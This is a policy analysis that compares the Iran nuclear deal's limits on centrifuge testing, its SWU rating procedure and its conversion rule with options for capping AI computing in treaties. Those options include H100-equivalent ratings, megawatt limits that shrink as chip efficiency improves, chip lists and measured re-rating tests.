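A ten-year ban on using better centrifuges does little good if the country spends those years perfecting them, so the annex also lists which models Iran could test with uranium and how many of each.

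| Model | Tests with uranium, years 1 to 10 |
|---|---|
| IR-4 | One machine, and a cascade of up to 10 |
| IR-5 | One machine |
| IR-6 | Single machines and "intermediate" cascades; up to 30 machines from July 2024 |
| IR-8 | The same as the IR-6 |
| IR-2m, IR-6s, IR-7 | None |

Iran could also run up to two single machines of each listed model without uranium. The annex gives no size for an intermediate cascade, but Iran's long-term plan, which the Institute for Science and International Security saw and transcribed, specifies roughly 10 IR-6 machines and then roughly 20, for about the same length of time. The IR-8 would be tested without uranium for a year and then move from one machine to three, ten and twenty.

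The machines in these tests had capacity but no output, so they could not add to Iran's stock of enriched uranium. Welded pipes recombined the enriched and depleted streams after the machines had separated them. Engineers could measure how well a cascade worked, but they were left with only natural uranium.

Iran could develop new centrifuge designs on computers, including at universities. It needed the Joint Commission's approval only when it wanted to build a prototype, and it then had to give the Commission a full presentation. Requiring approval at that stage was sensible because inspectors can find a prototype much more easily than a simulation, but it let Iran do a good deal of design work without approval.

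The IAEA's *Verification and Monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2016) confirms that Iran was within the limits on Implementation Day. Among other things, Iran had a single ten-machine IR-4 cascade and one IR-5 under test, and had not yet started on the IR-8.

How much the limits slowed Iran is harder to judge. According to the Institute for Science and International Security's *A Comprehensive Survey of Iran's Advanced Centrifuges* (2021), Iran began installing seven types of centrifuge in November 2019 that the deal did not allow, in addition to the seven it did. The Institute infers that development continued during the deal and had sped up in secret by the time the United States withdrew in May 2018, if not before. The evidence is circumstantial, because Iran could legally have designed all seven on computers and built them once it stopped observing the limits. Either way, Iran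 had designs ready to build when the restriction ended. Lifland has much the same worry about AI research between training runs, which is that improvements would pile up while a rule delayed their use.

The Institute considers the move from single machines to small cascades the critical step in developing a centrifuge. The deal allowed that step for the IR-6 and IR-8 from the first year, and the Institute thinks the parties did not enforce the IR-6 limits well enough. It concludes that only a complete stop or a moratorium can really limit centrifuge research.

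### Rating a working cascade

Once Iran could replace its IR-1s with better centrifuges, the parties had to decide how many IR-1s each better machine was worth. Paragraph 55 of the annex called for an agreed way to measure this by Implementation Day, and the parties finished it two days early. The Joint Commission worked in confidence, and according to the Washington Institute, none of its decisions were public until December 2016.

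The EEAS's *Procedure to determine the SWU attribution* (2016) covers two better models, the IR-2m and the IR-4. It works as follows:

1. Iran declares the normal settings of its cascades: the speed of the machines, the flows of gas in and out, the temperature and the layout.
2. The IAEA picks one cascade at random.
3. Iran runs that cascade on natural uranium for nine hours at a constant flow, which gives it time to settle.
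4. For the next three hours Iran collects all the product and tails in empty containers of known weight.
5. Iran and the IAEA both weigh the material. Iran analyzes half of the samples, and the IAEA analyzes the other half in its own laboratory.
6. Iran takes measurements at the normal feed flow, at 15% above it and at 15% below it, and then takes a second set on the same cascade.

The rating is the average of the two results at normal flow. Inspectors can ask for a repeat if the data look abnormal. If the two sides have different figures and cannot settle the disagreement, it goes to the Joint Commission.

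The calculation is the separative-work formula from earlier, scaled up to a year and divided among the machines:

SWU per machine per year = [P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − (P + W)·V(x_F)] × (T / t) / n

Here P and W are the kilograms of uranium in the product and tails, t is the duration of the measurement, T is the length of a year in the same units, and n is the number of machines in the cascade. Nobody has to weigh the feed, because it must contain P + W kilograms of uranium.

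For example, a cascade of 164 IR-2m machines, each doing 3.67 SWU per year, does about 602 SWU per year. A year has 2,920 three-hour periods, so the cascade does about 0.21 SWU during the test. If the product is at 3.5% and the tails are at 0.3%, the containers will hold about 48 grams of enriched uranium and 320 grams of tails. The official rating of thousands of machines would have been based on two such collections, which is presumably why both sides were to analyze them.

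The procedure's strength is that it measures a full cascade doing ordinary work, since centrifuges perform worse in a cascade than alone. The Institute for Science and International Security puts the IR-2m and IR-4 in production cascades at about 80% of their theoretical values. The H100-equivalent is instead based on a chip's peak speed, which no chip sustains on a real job. A closer copy of the Iran procedure would be to time a randomly chosen group of chips on a standard training task.

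The procedure was weaker in letting Iran choose the normal settings. A lower rating would have allowed it more machines, up to a ceiling, so it had a reason to declare slow settings. The IAEA might have learned from the readings at higher and lower flow that a cascade could do better, but those readings did not count toward the rating. Iran did have to test the same layout that it used for production, but the procedure contains no such requirement for speed or temperature.

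Suppose the IR-2m could do 5 SWU per year, but Iran declared settings at which it did 3.6. Under the conversion in its long-term plan, Iran could have installed 3,500 machines. The conversion would have credited them with 12,600 SWU per year, but they could have done 17,500. Inspectors who tracked the plant's production would probably have noticed if Iran ran the machines faster every day, but they could have missed the extra capacity if Iran kept it in reserve for a breakout. An AI company under a cap in H100-equivalents would have a similar reason to get its chips rated low, for example by supplying slow software for the test.

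The procedure also set a timetable. In the six months before year ten, Iran would take a practice measurement of a small IR-4 cascade and keep the results to itself. The first official rating would follow early in year 11, once Iran had installed a full cascade of either model, and the number of further cascades would depend on that rating. Iran and the IAEA would then repeat the measurement every eight months through year 13.

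### From a rating to a number of machines

The conversion is in Iran's long-term enrichment plan, which Iran gave to the IAEA in confidence. The public learned of the plan when the Associated Press obtained a copy in July 2016. Iran describes the plan as a voluntary commitment, but under paragraph 52 of the annex, Iran agreed to abide by the plan and the IAEA was to check each year that it did.

By the end of year 13, Iran could have installed between 2,500 and 3,500 IR-2m or IR-4 machines. If the machine's rating was 3.6 SWU per year or less, the number would be 3,500. If it was 5 or more, the number would be 2,500. Between those ratings the number would fall in inverse proportion, so that a machine 10% better would mean about 9% fewer machines. The results look like this:

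| Rating (SWU per year) | Machines allowed | Total capacity (SWU per year) |
|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 3,500 | 10,500 |
| 3.6 | 3,500 | 12,600 |
| 4.0 | about 3,150 | about 12,600 |
| 4.5 | about 2,800 | about 12,600 |
| 5.0 | 2,500 | 12,500 |
| 6.0 | 2,500 | 15,000 |

For machines rated between 3.6 and 5 SWU per year, the rule works as a performance-adjusted cap should. Total capacity stays at about 12,500 SWU per year whichever machine Iran chooses, so a better design brings no extra enrichment. If Iran used both models, it would calculate the share of each in proportion. Any IR-1s still running would also count, so keeping a thousand of them, at 1.0 SWU each, would have meant about 280 fewer machines rated at 3.6.

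Outside that range, the rule limits only the number of centrifuges. A centrifuge rated at 3.0 would leave Iran short of capacity, because it could not install more of them to compensate. One rated at 6 would give it 15,000 SWU per year, a fifth more than the rule otherwise allowed. The Institute for Science and International Security pointed out this gap in 2016 and thought it gave Iran an incentive to spin its centrifuges faster, which the Institute considered difficult but achievable. It found nothing in the plan or the published parts of the deal that prohibited such work.

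Another clause in the plan might have closed the gap. Every eight months, the number of machines would be adjusted "on a SWU equivalent basis" if their measured performance had changed. On its own, this clause would cut the allowance for a 6-SWU machine to about 2,080 and bring the total back to 12,500 SWU. But the conversion rule allows 2,500 machines for any rating of 5 or greater, and it is unclear from the plan which provision prevails. The parties would have had to resolve the conflict in the Joint Commission, with Iran already holding the extra machines.

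The gap need not be a drafting slip, because a rule of this kind needs some range over which its drafters expect it to apply. They expected the IR-2m and IR-4 to do roughly 4 SWU per year. The speed of AI chips rises much further from one generation to the next, so a ceiling like this would soon become the main part of a rule for chips. It would be simpler to set the total in units of work and divide it by the machine's rating to get the number of machines allowed, with no upper or lower limit on that number.

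The plan also let total capacity grow in a roughly straight line, from about 5,060 SWU per year with the 5,060 IR-1s to about 12,500, or about 2.5 times as much. Holding capacity level would have limited Iran to about 1,400 IR-2m machines at 3.67 SWU each, but the plan allowed about 3,400. The parties used the conversion to ease the limits at a known rate. The plan is therefore a precedent for the conversion method, but not for agreeing to a cap that stays fixed while machines improve.

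The conversion did not cover Iran's best machines, the IR-6 and IR-8, which the plan limited by number instead. In the second half of year 12 and in year 13, Iran could test one full cascade of each, with up to 150 IR-6s and 84 IR-8s. The Institute estimated that the IR-6s would add 975 SWU per year and the IR-8s 1,092, bringing the total to 14,567. These cascades may have counted toward the 12,500 instead of adding to it, because the plan's wording includes full-scale test cascades in Iran's installed capacity. The annex also limits production after year 10 to 200 complete machines of each model per year.

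### How far the ratings differ

Analysts' estimates of the same machine vary enough to affect how the conversion would have worked.

The IR-1 has the longest record. Arms Control Wonk (2006), a blog on nuclear weapons policy, derived an estimate of about 2.3 SWU per machine from Iran's plans for a plant where 48,000 machines would produce 30,000 kg of uranium enriched to 3.5% each year. Estimates fell sharply after the IAEA published figures on actual production. Arms Control Wonk's *Consensus Emerges on Iran's Centrifuges* (2010) lists five from different groups, ranging from 0.44 to 1.0 SWU. The blog declared a truce in the groups' long dispute, which it called the "SWU Wars," because their ranges now mostly overlapped.

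The better machines have fewer independent estimates. The main ones come from the Institute for Science and International Security and from Iran Watch's *Iran's Centrifuges* (2025). Two later calculations use IAEA data on actual production. One is in *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring Report* (Albright, Burkhard and Faragasso, 2025), and the other is in *Iran's Stockpile of Highly Enriched Uranium*, by the Princeton physicist Goldston. All figures are in SWU per year per machine.

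| Source | IR-1 | IR-2m | IR-4 | IR-6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal's procedure | 1.0, fixed | To be measured | To be measured | Not covered |
| Institute for Science and International Security, 2016 | 0.9–1.0 | 3.7 | 3.8 | 6.5 |
| Institute for Science and International Security, 2021 | 0.5–1.0 | 3.67 | 3.3 | 5.25 |
| Iran Watch | 0.8 | 4–5 | 4–5 | 6–10 |
| Albright and colleagues | 0.9 | – | – | 5 |
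| Goldston | – | – | – | 5.2 |
| Iranian claims, from Voûte and Lincy | 2–3 | 4–6 | 6 | 10 |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Iran Watch bases its IR-2m and IR-4 figures on the Pakistani machine from which Iran developed them, while the Institute's are for production cascades. The figure for the IR-6 also depends on what is measured. In 2016 the Institute gave it a theoretical value of 8.1 and an achieved value of 6.8 in single machines and small cascades, and estimated 6.5 for a full cascade. It lowered its estimate to about 5.25 after Iran had run large numbers of the machines. *The IR-6 Centrifuge Needs Further Development* (Albright and Burkhard, 2022) reports that the machine reached only about half its theoretical value and two thirds of the value expected in production.

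The IR-4's two ratings fall on either side of the point where the conversion changes. At 3.8, Iran could have installed about 3,300 of them, with a total capacity of about 12,600 SWU per year. At 3.3, it could have installed 3,500, with a total capacity of 11,550 SWU. The IR-2m, which the Institute has consistently rated near 3.7, would have been the slightly better choice. Neither machine comes close to 5 on these figures, so the gap at the top of the rule was probably less urgent than it looked.

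Iran's claims look very different, since a 6-SWU machine would be well into the gap, but the difference may be mostly one of units. Iran Watch suggests that Iranian officials may count kilograms of uranium hexafluoride, the gas in the centrifuges, while most analysts count only the uranium in it. That would make Iran's figures 1.47 times higher. Dividing by 1.47 lowers the claim for the IR-4 from 6 to 4.1 and the claim for the IR-6 from 10 to 6.8, the same figure the Institute had reported for the IR-6 in small tests. The higher claim for the IR-8 falls from 24 to 16.3, close to the Institute's theoretical value of 16.2. These matches make the explanation fairly convincing, at least for these models.

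A footnote in the plan avoids this confusion by defining a SWU in kilograms of uranium. Without it, the two sides could have agreed on "5 SWU" and meant machines that differed in capacity by almost half. Stating the number format would serve the same purpose in an agreement on chips.

The two most recent ratings of the IR-6 are the closest together, and neither needed a special test. Albright and colleagues used IAEA figures on two linked IR-6 cascades at Fordow, which produced about 69 kg of 60% uranium in 65 days from 20% feed. With tails at 4%, each kilogram takes about 4.5 SWU, so the cascades did about 310 SWU, a rate of 1,740 a year. Iran Watch counts 350 machines in the two cascades, which gives 5.0 SWU a year each. Goldston used two other sets of production figures to calculate 912 SWU a year for a cascade of 175, or 5.2 each. Inspectors can therefore rate a centrifuge quite well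 from its ordinary output if they know what went in, what came out and how many machines were running. They can also use this method to check a country that declares slow settings for its official test.

### A rule that never took effect

The IAEA verified the limits on centrifuge model and number, and Iran's main plant operated under them for several years. The SWU conversion was never applied to any centrifuge, because its first official measurement could not have taken place before January 2026, and the deal had collapsed by then.

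According to Voûte and Lincy, Iran had started enriching with IR-2m machines at its main plant by November 2020, about five years before the plan would have allowed it and without any rating from the Joint Commission. Iran ended the deal's extra monitoring in February 2021. By late May 2025, on Iran Watch's count, it had installed about 11,400 IR-2m and IR-4 machines, more than three times the maximum that the conversion would have permitted in 2029. Israeli and American attacks the following month destroyed or disabled all of Iran's almost 22,000 installed centrifuges, according to the Institute for Science and International Security's *Analysis of IAEA Iran Verification and Monitoring and NPT Safeguards Reports* (2025). The IAEA (2025) reported to its board that it stopped its verification work in Iran when the attacks began.

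So nobody knows whether Iran would have declared its settings honestly, how often the two laboratories would have disagreed, or how the Joint Commission would have handled a machine rated above 5. The procedure looks technically sound, and the later calculations from production data suggest that a fair rating was possible. But nobody has tested whether a government would remove working machines because a new measurement was higher than the last.

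Analysts still convert centrifuge capacity into IR-1 equivalents in their own estimates. Albright and colleagues estimate that the machines enriching uranium at Iran's main Natanz plant in February 2025 had a capacity of 33,418 SWU per year. They convert this to 37,131 IR-1 equivalents by assuming 0.9 SWU per year for each IR-1. At the deal's official value of 1.0, the total would be 33,418.

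## How much computing a fixed megawatt buys as chips improve

A cap stated only in megawatts allows more computing whenever an owner replaces old chips with more efficient ones, because it has no counterpart to the Iran deal's conversion rule. How fast the allowed computing grows depends mainly on how quickly chipmakers raise operations per joule.

### The trend in operations per joule

Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that AI hardware improves by roughly 40% a year. At that rate, the computing a megawatt can support doubles about every two years.

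Estimates of how fast chips' energy efficiency improves depend on which chips are counted. *Scaling Intelligence* (2025), a white paper from the Electric Power Research Institute, compares two samples. Nine widely used AI chips released since 2019 improved by 40% a year (confidence interval 30 to 60%), while a larger sample of processors from 2010 to 2023 improved by 26% a year (23 to 29%). The larger sample gives a more precise estimate, but the smaller one is probably closer to what the biggest data centers buy.

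Nvidia's recent chips mostly fall within this range. The table gives each chip's power, excluding the rest of its server. The Rubin's speed comes from Wccftech's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin achieves 40 million times more compute in 10 years*, and its lower and higher power settings come from AgentWiki's *NVIDIA Vera Rubin*, a less authoritative source.

| Chip | Year | 8-bit operations per second | Power | 8-bit operations per joule |
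|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | Late 2022 | 2.0 × 10^15 | 700 W | 2.8 × 10^12 |
| B200 | Late 2024 | 4.5 × 10^15 | 1,000 W | 4.5 × 10^12 |
| Rubin | 2026 | 17.5 × 10^15 | 1,800–2,300 W | 7.6–9.7 × 10^12 |

EPRI calculates that the B200 is 62% more efficient than the H100, a gain of 27% a year. The Rubin is 2.7 to 3.4 times as efficient as the H100 after about four years, or a gain of 28 to 36% a year. Some gains are faster, as with Google's in-house AI chip, the TPU, whose sixth generation was 67% more efficient than a version released just over a year before.

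### One gigawatt, four years apart

Suppose a site is allowed to draw 1 gigawatt in total. That size is realistic, since Epoch AI estimates that the largest AI data center, xAI's Colossus 2, has about 950 megawatts of IT power. If the site's total power is 1.2 times its IT power, 833 megawatts reach the computers.

An H100 uses 1.48 kilowatts of IT power, including its share of the server and other equipment. The site therefore holds about 562,000 H100s, which is also its capacity in H100-equivalents.

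A Rubin chip uses more power than an H100. Koparkar (2026), in *NVIDIA Sweeps MLPerf Training and Endpoints as Vera Rubin Debuts*, reports results from MLPerf, a set of standard industry tests. In one test, a system with 32 Rubins used 100.9 kilowatts, or 3.15 kilowatts per chip. Adding 14% for other equipment, as for the H100, brings this to 3.59 kilowatts per chip.

| | H100 | Rubin |
|---|---|---|
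| IT power per chip | 1.48 kW | 3.59 kW |
| Chips on 833 MW | 562,000 | 232,000 |
| H100-equivalents per chip | 1 | 8.84 |
| Site capacity in H100-equivalents | 562,000 | 2.05 million |

The site with Rubins has less than half as many chips but 3.65 times the computing. That is a gain of 38% a year over four years, very close to Epoch AI's trend.

Nvidia's own planning figure is higher, at 40,000 Rubins for a 100-megawatt site. At that rate, a gigawatt site would hold 400,000 Rubins, equivalent to 3.5 million H100s, or 6.3 times the capacity of the H100 site. But that leaves only 2.5 kilowatts per chip, less than the Rubins in the MLPerf test used even before cooling. Nvidia probably assumes that the chips seldom all run at full power, in which case they could not all reach their peak speed at once. The lower estimate is safer for setting a cap.

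### Where the gain comes from

Part of the gain comes from calculating with shorter numbers rather than from general improvements in circuits. AI chips can work with numbers of different lengths, usually 16, 8 or 4 bits. Shorter numbers need less circuitry and less energy per operation, but they are less precise, and a model trained with them may turn out worse.

According to NVIDIA's specification for the 100-megawatt site, the same 40,000 chips can do 160 × 10^18 operations per second at 16 bits, 700 × 10^18 at 8 bits and 1,400 × 10^18 at 4 bits in training. When running finished models at 4 bits, they can do 2,000 × 10^18, more than twelve times the 16-bit speed.

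The H100 runs twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16, and the Rubin more than four times as fast. Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) gives the H100 about 1.4 × 10^12 operations per joule at 16 bits, or just under 10^15 operations per second. A Rubin does 4 × 10^15 per second at 16 bits. Because each Rubin also needs more power, the Rubin site does about 1.7 times as much 16-bit computing as the H100 site, a gain of only 14% a year. The rest of the 8-bit gain, a factor of 2.2, comes from Nvidia speeding up the 8-bit format much more than the 16-bit one.

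An owner who also switched from 8-bit training on H100s to 4-bit training on Rubins would have about 7.3 times as many operations per second on the same gigawatt, though those operations might be less useful. EPRI similarly notes that moving from 16 bits to 8 doubles efficiency in theory but may deliver less if training suffers or the chips spend more time waiting. Gains from lower precision must also run out eventually, because precision can't fall much below 4 bits. The overall trend may therefore slow unless ordinary hardware improvement speeds up.

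Servers have also become more efficient. Epoch AI estimates that an H100 server draws 1.82 times as much power as its AI chips alone, while its figures for Nvidia's later GB200 system imply a ratio of about 1.5.

Better cooling gives a smaller gain, and that gain is limited. In 2023, total power averaged 1.43 times IT power across American data centers but only 1.14 times at specialized AI sites. The ratio can't fall below 1, so an owner at 1.14 could add at most 14% more computing this way. A treaty could remove this loophole by metering IT power instead of total power.

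### How fast the limit would have to fall

If efficiency rises by a fraction g each year, the power limit must fall each year to 1/(1 + g) of its previous level to hold computing constant. At 40% efficiency growth, the limit falls to 1/1.4, or 71%, a cut of 29% a year. The table also includes 33% and 52%, the low and high rates in EPRI's forecast. The higher rate assumes that training moves to 8-bit numbers within five years.

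| Yearly gain in efficiency | Yearly cut needed | A 1 GW limit after five years of cuts | Computing after five years with no cuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 21% | 315 MW | 3.2 times |
| 33% | 25% | 240 MW | 4.2 times |
| 40% | 29% | 186 MW | 5.4 times |
| 52% | 34% | 123 MW | 8.1 times |

In the 1-gigawatt example, Rubins could match the original 562,000 H100s on about 274 megawatts.

These figures assume that the owner always has the newest chips. In practice, an owner might replace a quarter of them each year. If computing per megawatt grows by 40% a year, that site would have about 65% of the capacity of one filled with new chips, but its capacity would still grow by 40% a year. Gradual replacement delays the loosening of the cap by roughly a year but does not slow it.

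### Adding up unlike chips

The size of any correction depends on how many H100s a newer chip equals. Unlike enrichment work, computing has several reasonable measures, and the number of H100s varies with the measure used.

| Measure | H100s per Rubin | Capacity of the 1 GW Rubin site |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit peak speed | 4.0 | 0.94 million |
| Memory bandwidth | About 6 | 1.4 million |
| 8-bit peak speed | 8.8 | 2.05 million |
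| Rubin's 4-bit training speed against the H100's 8-bit speed | 17.7 | 4.1 million |

Memory bandwidth is the rate at which a chip can fetch data from its memory. It matters most for running finished models, because the chip often waits for data instead of calculating.

*Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI Futures Project's earlier scenario AI 2027, defines an H100-equivalent by "total processing performance", which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number. For the H100, 1,979 × 8 gives about 15,800. Under this measure, doing twice as many operations on numbers half as long does not raise a chip's rating, so the Rubin is worth 8.8 H100s in training at either 8 or 4 bits. But if 4-bit training produces equally good models, the Rubin does twice as much useful work at 4 bits for the same rating. For running AI research agents,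 the forecast uses memory bandwidth instead.

*Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance* (Li, 2026) combines speed, memory and communication between chips in an index of how well a chip runs trained models. According to Li's *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, the world's capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year by that index, while 8-bit computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

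Unusual chip designs are even harder to count. *The case for more fine-grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that the usual bandwidth figures cover separate memory chips and miss designs that build the memory into the processor. The Groq 3, one such chip, does 1.2 × 10^15 operations per second at 8 bits, according to Wccftech, or 0.6 of an H100's speed. Its built-in memory delivers 150 terabytes per second, about 45 times what an H100's memory does. That memory holds only 500 megabytes, so running a large model takes many chips, but a cap based on 8-bit speed would still badly undercount a site full of them.

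The AI Futures Project's proposal for sharing out computing faces the same problem, because a company's log lists hours on many kinds of chips. Larsen and Dean would have companies publish the ratios they use to convert hours on one kind of chip into hours on another. This is a useful safeguard, since two companies that rate the same chip differently would have to explain why.

A mistaken ratio does less harm in their proposal than it would under an absolute cap. If a company has 100,000 H100s and 100,000 Rubins and does all its capabilities research on the Rubins, that research uses 90% of its computing when each Rubin counts as 8.8 H100s and 80% when each counts as 4. But the company's total falls from about 980,000 H100-equivalents to 500,000, so under an absolute cap the lower ratio could let it nearly double its fleet.

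### Allowing only listed chips

The simplest remedy would be to freeze the type of chip, as the Iran deal froze the type of centrifuge for its first ten years. A treaty could list the H100 and older chips and bar all others from capped sites. Inspectors would check the model and serial number of a sample of chips and read the power meter. A body like the deal's Joint Commission would decide whether to add chips to the list.

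A 1-gigawatt site can power about 562,000 H100s. Without a change in chip type, better cooling could raise that number to only about 675,000, even if cooling and other losses took no power.

The owner could still gain from changes that don't alter a chip's name or rated speed. IFP describes Nvidia's H200 as essentially an H100 with more memory. If a treaty listed chips by peak speed, the H200 would count as an H100 but run many trained models faster. Owners could also pair listed chips with better networking or find faster software for them. The list would therefore need to specify memory and networking as well as the processor.

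An efficiency threshold would be easier to maintain than a list of chip names. AI 2027 counts only chips that are at least roughly a quarter as efficient as an H100. A treaty could similarly set an upper threshold, allowing any chip no more efficient than the H100. But someone would then have to measure efficiency, which would make the freeze much less simple.

It would also waste power, because the H100 site would use 1,000 megawatts for work that Rubins could do with 274. Spare parts would be a problem too. By January 2026, the H100 brought in less than 10% of Nvidia's AI revenue, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*, so a treaty might depend on a manufacturer continuing to make an outdated product.

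### Converting megawatts by a measured test

A re-rating rule would set the allowance in H100-equivalents and use a test to work out how much power each site may have:

allowed megawatts = allowance in H100-equivalents × kilowatts per H100-equivalent ÷ 1,000

If total site power is 1.2 times IT power, an H100 site needs 1.78 kilowatts per H100-equivalent and a Rubin site needs 0.49. An allowance of 562,000 H100-equivalents would therefore permit the H100 site 1,000 megawatts and the Rubin site 274. The power meter would still be the everyday way to check compliance, but the permitted number of megawatts would change with the chips.

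Inspectors could test a random sample of chips, as in the deal's procedure for centrifuges, timing them on a standard training task and measuring the electricity they used. MLPerf Training already measures how long a system takes to train various models to a set accuracy. *MLPerf Power* (2024) adds a method for measuring the energy use of machines ranging from tiny devices to large clusters.

Inspectors could probably measure the performance of a few hundred chips and scale up the result. In the results Koparkar reports, 256 Rubin chips trained one model in 16 minutes and 1,024 trained it in about four, close to a perfect fourfold speedup. However, a site with 200,000 chips may lose more time to communication between them.

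The harder problem is that existing tests are designed for companies that want high scores. Companies enter MLPerf to sell their products, and its reviewers look for results that are too good. Under a cap, a data center's owner would want a low score. It could supply slow software, ask for a 16-bit test and then do its real work at 4 bits, or choose a task on which its chips score poorly. In training, a Rubin is at most about twice as fast as a chip in Nvidia's previous system, the GB300. But in a provisional test on AI agents, each Rubin produced about 28 times as much text per second, and about 11 times as much per watt. That test required a minimum speed for each user, which probably hurt the older chips more. Still, a training test alone would badly underrate a site that mostly runs agents.

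Inspectors could rate each type of chip by the best verified result anyone has achieved with it, instead of by the owner's own test. Sellers would then supply much of the evidence, because they want buyers to see how fast their chips are. This works less well for a company that designs chips for its own use, because it has no buyers to persuade. For those chips, inspectors could compare the test with the owner's ordinary training runs, much as analysts rated Iran's IR-6 centrifuge from the uranium it produced. Separate ratings for training and running AI models would also help, provided the higher rating determined the site's allowance.

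Inspectors would need to test a new chip when it arrived and retest it occasionally, because software keeps improving. *InferenceMAX* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) describes hardware as improving in yearly jumps and software every day. Its public benchmark reports the text produced per megawatt of power supplied, which is close to the measure a re-rating rule would require.

### Restricting the development of better chips

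A treaty could also copy the Iran deal's limits on research and stop more efficient chips from reaching the market. The natural place to enforce this is the chip factory. Before volume production began, a designer would submit samples to a government laboratory or an international agency, which would measure operations per joule in every number format and reject any chip above a ceiling.

There are few enough designers to make this conceivable. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* covers five major vendors: Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. But a designer could submit a chip with its fastest circuits switched off and let buyers turn them on later through software. It could also keep designing better chips on computers and have them ready when the restriction ended, as Iran may have done with its centrifuges.

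The ceiling would not restrict chips already on the market. If it had taken effect when the Rubin was released, owners of H100 sites could still have multiplied their computing capacity by 3.65 by switching to Rubins. A government would therefore also need one of the other rules, at least until every site had upgraded.

A ceiling on chip efficiency would do a lot of harm to everyone else, since chips that make AI cheaper to run also save electricity and help with other scientific computing. EPRI notes that computers have become 30 to 55% more energy-efficient each year since 1950, and it expects theoretical limits to leave room for at least another decade of progress. With a ceiling, governments would give up that progress to avoid a test they could probably make work. A ceiling makes sense mainly for people who want a halt and think owners would cheat on any rating.

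### Whether a predictable trend is good enough

Supporters of a fixed megawatt limit can still argue that it is worth having, because it would substantially slow the growth in computing even though it would not stop it. Chip efficiency is only one source of that growth. According to EPRI, the computing used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold each year, while chips have become at most about 40% more efficient. The rest comes from longer runs and much more power. If a cap stopped the growth in power, a developer that kept lengthening its runs by 26% a year could increase its computing by about 76% a year (1.26 × 1.4) instead of 300%. Even that may be hard to sustain, because runs already exceed 100 days.

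A treaty could also account for the trend by lowering the power limit by a set percentage each year, which would require no chip tests. Suppose its drafters expected efficiency to grow by 33% a year and it grew by 40%. After five years, computing would be 29% above the intended level, whereas under a fixed limit it would be more than five times that level. If efficiency grew by 52% a year, computing would be almost twice the intended level, even with the yearly reductions. These errors are tolerable if the parties can correct the schedule every year or two. Owners would be worse off, however, because they would have to switch off working machines or buy new ones every year.

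The cost argument is weaker than it looks. Epoch AI estimates that a gigawatt of IT power costs $38 billion to build, including $26 billion for servers and networking. Replacing that equipment across the 833 megawatts in the example would therefore cost about $22 billion, compared with $32 billion for a new site of the same size. Epoch AI also finds that the cost of AI chips per watt has barely changed over time, so each replacement costs about the same but provides far more computing. Replacement can also require building work, because a rack of 72 Rubins would draw about 227 kilowatts at the power reported in the MLPerf test, and many older halls could not supply or cool it without alterations.

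These costs would slow some owners down, but a cap would give them a stronger reason to pay. A company that wants more computing today can build another site, but under a cap on its total power, its main way to add computing would be to install new chips.

Forecasts of how much work a megawatt will support are least dependable for running AI agents. *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt* (Koparkar, August 2026) reported, using Nvidia's own measurements, that Rubin systems did up to 30 times as much agent work per megawatt as the GB300. Even the roughly 11-fold gain in the later MLPerf result equals about seven years of progress at 40% a year. Part of that gain may reflect the choice of test, but a government that based its schedule of cuts on training efficiency could still be far off. A plain cap with scheduled cuts is therefore better suited to limiting large training runs than to limiting how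 many AI agents a company can put to work on research.

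## What a capacity limit says about output

If chips and centrifuges stopped improving, a limit on machines would fix capacity exactly. Governments would still care mostly about output, because a centrifuge endangers nobody until it has enriched some uranium. To judge how a capacity limit affects output, they need to know how much work a dangerous product takes and how much of that work the owner has already done. For uranium, they can estimate both fairly well.

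### From centrifuges to breakout time

The IAEA's significant quantity, 25 kg of uranium-235, is just under 28 kg of uranium enriched to 90%. Heinonen applied his figure of about 5,000 SWU per bomb to Iran's centrifuges in *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, a Washington Institute fact sheet from shortly before the deal. The 5,060 IR-1s the deal allowed would do that much work in almost exactly a year at their official rating of 1.0 SWU a year each.

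The separative-work formula gives about 5,360 SWU if the plant leaves 0.3% uranium-235 in the tails. A state in a hurry could leave more uranium-235 in the tails and do less separative work, so 5,000 SWU is a reasonable round number.

The one-year figure assumes that Iran starts with natural uranium. If it already has enriched uranium, part of the work is done. The table applies the formula to one significant quantity and assumes that the state has enough of each starting material. In the cases that start with enriched uranium, the operator strips the leftovers to natural concentration.

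| Starting material | Uranium needed | Work left | Time for 5,060 IR-1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 6,070 kg | 5,360 SWU | 55 weeks |
| 3.67% | 840 kg | 1,460 SWU | 15 weeks |
| 20% | 129 kg | 430 SWU | 31 days |
| 60% | 42 kg | 115 SWU | 8 days |

These are minimum times, since the operator would probably have to reconnect the cascades first.

Before the deal, Iran's stock of enriched uranium shortened its breakout time about as much as doubling its working centrifuges would have. Heinonen estimated that the 9,000 IR-1s then working would need six to seven months starting from natural uranium, but three months if Iran fed them from its store of 7.5 to 8 tonnes of uranium hexafluoride enriched to 3.5%. Running another 9,000 machines on natural uranium would also have cut the time to about three months.

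### Why the deal also limited stock and enrichment

The annex published by the EEAS therefore adds two limits on output. For 15 years, five years longer than the limit on machines, Iran could not enrich uranium above 3.67% or keep more than 300 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to that level.

Those 300 kg of gas contain about 203 kg of uranium, a quarter of the amount in the table. Only 7.4 kg of that is uranium-235, so Iran could not have made a bomb from the gas alone, however many centrifuges it had. The gas would still have saved Iran about 950 SWU, or a little over two months of work for the permitted machines.

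On paper, then, the deal left a breakout time of about ten months. But at 0.8 SWU each, which is closer to the performance analysts observed, 5,060 IR-1s would take a year to do the remaining 4,050 SWU. *Coming Up Short*, a simplified public calculation, estimates nine months of enrichment plus time to rearrange the cascades, for a total closer to a year. The Arms Control Association's *Appendix D* puts the combined effect of the limits at more than a year.

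The 300 kg limit would have been nearly useless without the 3.67% limit. The same weight of gas enriched to 20% would contain more than enough uranium for a bomb, and enriching it to weapons grade would take only another month. At 60%, it would contain enough for almost five bombs.

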